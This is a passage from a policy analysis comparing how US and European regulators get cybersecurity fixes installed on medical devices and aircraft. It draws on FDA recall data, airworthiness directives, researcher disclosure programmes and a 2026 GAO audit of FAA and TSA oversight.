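The FDA closes a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts, even if some devices still lack the fix. GAO found in 2011 that companies often could not locate, correct or remove every device. Insurance Journal (2011) reported this problem in 21 high-risk recalls. If those were among the 53 recalls that GAO studied in depth, the problem affected about 40% of that sample.

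The FDA previously had no criteria for judging whether a company had corrected or removed enough devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* reports that the agency has since set thresholds based on the seriousness of the recall. It also considers how many devices the company distributed and how long they had been on the market. These thresholds help only if someone checks the results, and FDA officials told GAO for the 2025 report that they often lacked the staff to read manufacturers' progress reports or visit hospitals. A federal hiring freeze then stopped the agency from filling three new recall positions.

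None of these figures separates security flaws from other defects. The FDA has counted its cybersecurity recalls but not the devices they fixed, and nobody else appears to have published a completion rate. Uptake probably depends more on what patients have to do than on the recall process, because Abbott's self-installing transmitter patch reached a far larger share of patients than its pacemaker update did under the same regulator.

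### Airworthiness directives

The evidence for airworthiness directives also comes from individual cases, but the A320 case is much stronger than any in medicine. Three days after EASA's order, more than 98% of the potentially affected aircraft needed no further work. Airbus had also told airlines to act, so the order does not account for the whole result, but it ruled out the partial uptake common in medical recalls.

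That order dealt with a safety defect. The order to fit locks on certain Bombardier jets dealt with a security weakness, but there is no public data on how many owners fitted them before the deadline. Directives are the best-supported way to get an existing fix installed, but most of the evidence for them comes from outside security.

### Coordinated disclosure and legal protection for researchers

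Outside researchers find many of the flaws that manufacturers later fix. In Medcrypt's 2025 analysis, 68% of advisories credited or mentioned researchers, and 27 of the 40 largest device makers had a public programme for receiving reports of flaws. These programmes tell researchers whom to contact, and manufacturers often promise not to sue those who follow the rules.

These figures show that disclosure is productive, but not how much faster it gets flaws fixed. Measuring that requires the dates of each private report and its fix, and companies seldom publish both. A disclosure programme also can't force a manufacturer to act. Researchers who studied the Boeing 737's maintenance connector reported their findings in 2020 and were still proposing remedies six years later.

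In the United States, researchers also need protection from laws written for other purposes. Temporary copyright exemptions have covered research on certain medical devices since October 2016, and the Librarian of Congress reconsiders them every three years. In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law. Manufacturers can still sue on other grounds, as St. Jude did for defamation.

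No study appears to isolate the effect of these protections. The first exemption for medical devices took effect only two months before the FDA's 2016 guidance, so the rise in advisories afterwards could be due to either, both or neither. Researchers could compare manufacturers before and after they opened a disclosure programme with companies that have none. But companies that invite reports may already take security more seriously, which would make the programmes look more effective than they are.

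The case for legal protection therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurements. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may stay silent or sell the finding to someone who will not tell the manufacturer. The permanent exemptions Christian Dameff requested from Congress still seem worth having. They would not stop criminals, but copyright law is unlikely to be deterring them now.

### Duties on hospitals and airlines

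Rules for the organisations that use the equipment are the least tested in both fields. The closest the United States comes to a security requirement for hospitals is a 2021 law that rewards them for following recommended practices. There appear to be no public figures on how many hospitals adopted the practices because of the law, or on whether those that did had fewer intrusions.

Hospitals that adopt recommended practices probably have more money and staff than those that don't. If they also suffer fewer attacks, the practices may be only part of the reason. Researchers could test this fairly by following similar hospitals that adopted the practices at different times.

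The most specific number for airlines comes from GAO's July 2026 audit, which reports that TSA inspectors found 91.8% of airlines operating from US airports met the agency's required security standards in fiscal year 2024. The figure covers security in general, so an airline's result may depend on matters unrelated to computers. It also measures only compliance, which doesn't show how hard an airline's systems are to attack.

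Europe's Part-IS rules are too new to have a useful record. The first results may look bad even if the rules work, because airlines will be reporting incidents they did not have to report before.

### What the July 2026 GAO audit measured

GAO's audit is the most detailed recent public assessment of how the US government oversees aviation cybersecurity. GAO found that the FAA had fully met three of its seven objectives for protecting its own networks and partly met the other four.

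Monitoring was one of the weaker areas. In 2024, the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA was not monitoring 62 of 85 air traffic systems in near real time, because of concerns about safety and disruption to air traffic. The FAA told GAO that it had since added monitoring to 20 of the 62, retired one and found six unsuitable, which left 35. GAO also reviewed the security paperwork for eight FAA systems and found that only one had a current assessment. Two were operating without having gone through the initial authorisation that the FAA's handbook requires.

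The TSA was relying on a 2018 cybersecurity plan that no longer matched the strategy of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, and did not identify the offices responsible for carrying it out. Both departments agreed with GAO's recommendations.

GAO was more positive about aircraft. It judged that the FAA's certification process and the rule proposed in 2024 together matched all the key practices GAO had identified. These include assessing threats, testing protections and checking them again when someone modifies the system.

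GAO's audit is good evidence on whether the FAA follows its own plans, but it cannot show whether certification has made aircraft harder to attack. The networks in the first finding are the FAA's own ground systems, which aircraft depend on, not the networks on board airliners. An air traffic system with an overdue assessment could still be well protected. For aircraft, GAO compared the FAA's procedures with recommended ones and did not report any attempt to break into an aircraft or repeat a manufacturer's tests. A manufacturer could follow a good procedure and still miss a serious flaw.

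### Liability

There is even less evidence that liability has improved security. Morgan Lewis predicts that section 524B will make False Claims Act cases easier, but a prediction is not evidence of an effect. In the main medical device case so far, Illumina agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle. One settlement cannot show whether other manufacturers changed their behaviour, and any improvement at Illumina could also be due to the FDA's 2022 warning about its software.

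Lawsuits could even make security worse. A whistleblower can use an engineer's memo about an unfixed flaw as evidence, so a cautious company may discourage such memos, and fewer of its employees would then know about the flaw. Researchers could look for this by checking whether manufacturers publish fewer advisories after a large settlement. No one has yet measured an effect in either direction.

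### What the two fields could borrow from each other

Aviation regulators have much more power over equipment already in use:

| | Aircraft | Medical devices in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a binding order | Owners and operators | Manufacturers, importers, distributors or retailers |
| Can the regulator stop use at once? | Yes | It can make the manufacturer tell hospitals to stop |
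| How often regulators use this power | Regularly | Four ordered recalls, none since 1992 |
| Does anyone know where each unit is? | Yes, every aircraft has a registration | Often not |
| Public information on security flaws | Little | Many advisories, few figures on results |

Medicine's most obvious gap is in tracking where devices are. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a proposal by Mooghali and colleagues that health systems track equipment with unique device identifiers, which work somewhat like aircraft registrations. Hospitals would have to record each identifier and update the record when a device moves, which takes staff time. But without such records, a hospital ordered to stop using a pump would miss any it couldn't find.

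Giving a regulator the power to stop hospitals using a device would be riskier. Suppose a hospital has 500 pumps and needs 400 of them at any time. A regulator bans the use of one model, which makes up 200 of the pumps, until each pump has had a half-hour update. The hospital is then 100 pumps short, and two technicians, who can update 32 pumps in an eight-hour day, would need more than three working days to make up the shortfall.

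The ban leaves 300 pumps for 400 patients. The hospital is short of pumps for just over three days, which adds up to about 156 patient-days without a pump. If the regulator instead lets the hospital keep using the pumps while technicians update the spare ones, no patient goes without. All 200 pumps still get the update within a week, but this allows about 625 device-days of exposure.

The second option is clearly better if nobody is known to be attacking the pumps, because going without a pump would certainly cause harm, while an attack may never happen. The ban makes more sense during an attack that could change doses. If no update exists yet, a ban would leave the hospital 100 pumps short every day until the manufacturer finished one, which could take months.

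A deadline for installing a finished fix would therefore suit hospitals better than an immediate ban. It would also give them a reason to schedule the work, which they don't have when an update is optional. Congress would probably have to set this deadline, because the FDA mainly regulates manufacturers. FDA officials have said they have not yet identified a need for more powers over cybersecurity, and the agency can already direct manufacturers to fix flaws. But officials told GAO that when a manufacturer starts a recall itself, they cannot make it follow the FDA's recommendations on how to carry out the recall. GAO recommended that the health department consider whether the agency needs more authority over these recalls.

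The aviation industry could learn from medicine's openness. Anyone can count medical device advisories, see which manufacturers publish them and debate what the numbers mean. There are far fewer public advisories on aircraft systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing have answered researchers by citing test results that outsiders cannot read. Aviation regulators could publish how many security flaws manufacturers report each year, how serious they are and how long the fixes take. Attackers would gain almost nothing from these totals if they left out aircraft names and technical details.

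More openness could create pressure to ground aircraft whenever someone reports a flaw, which would be very expensive if no fix existed. Grounding 6,000 airliners for 60 days, the time the FDA's 2016 guidance allows for a fix, would remove 360,000 aircraft-days of service. If exploiting a flaw requires physical access to a parked aircraft, a regulator could reasonably let airlines keep flying while they guard the access point, and set a deadline for the permanent fix.
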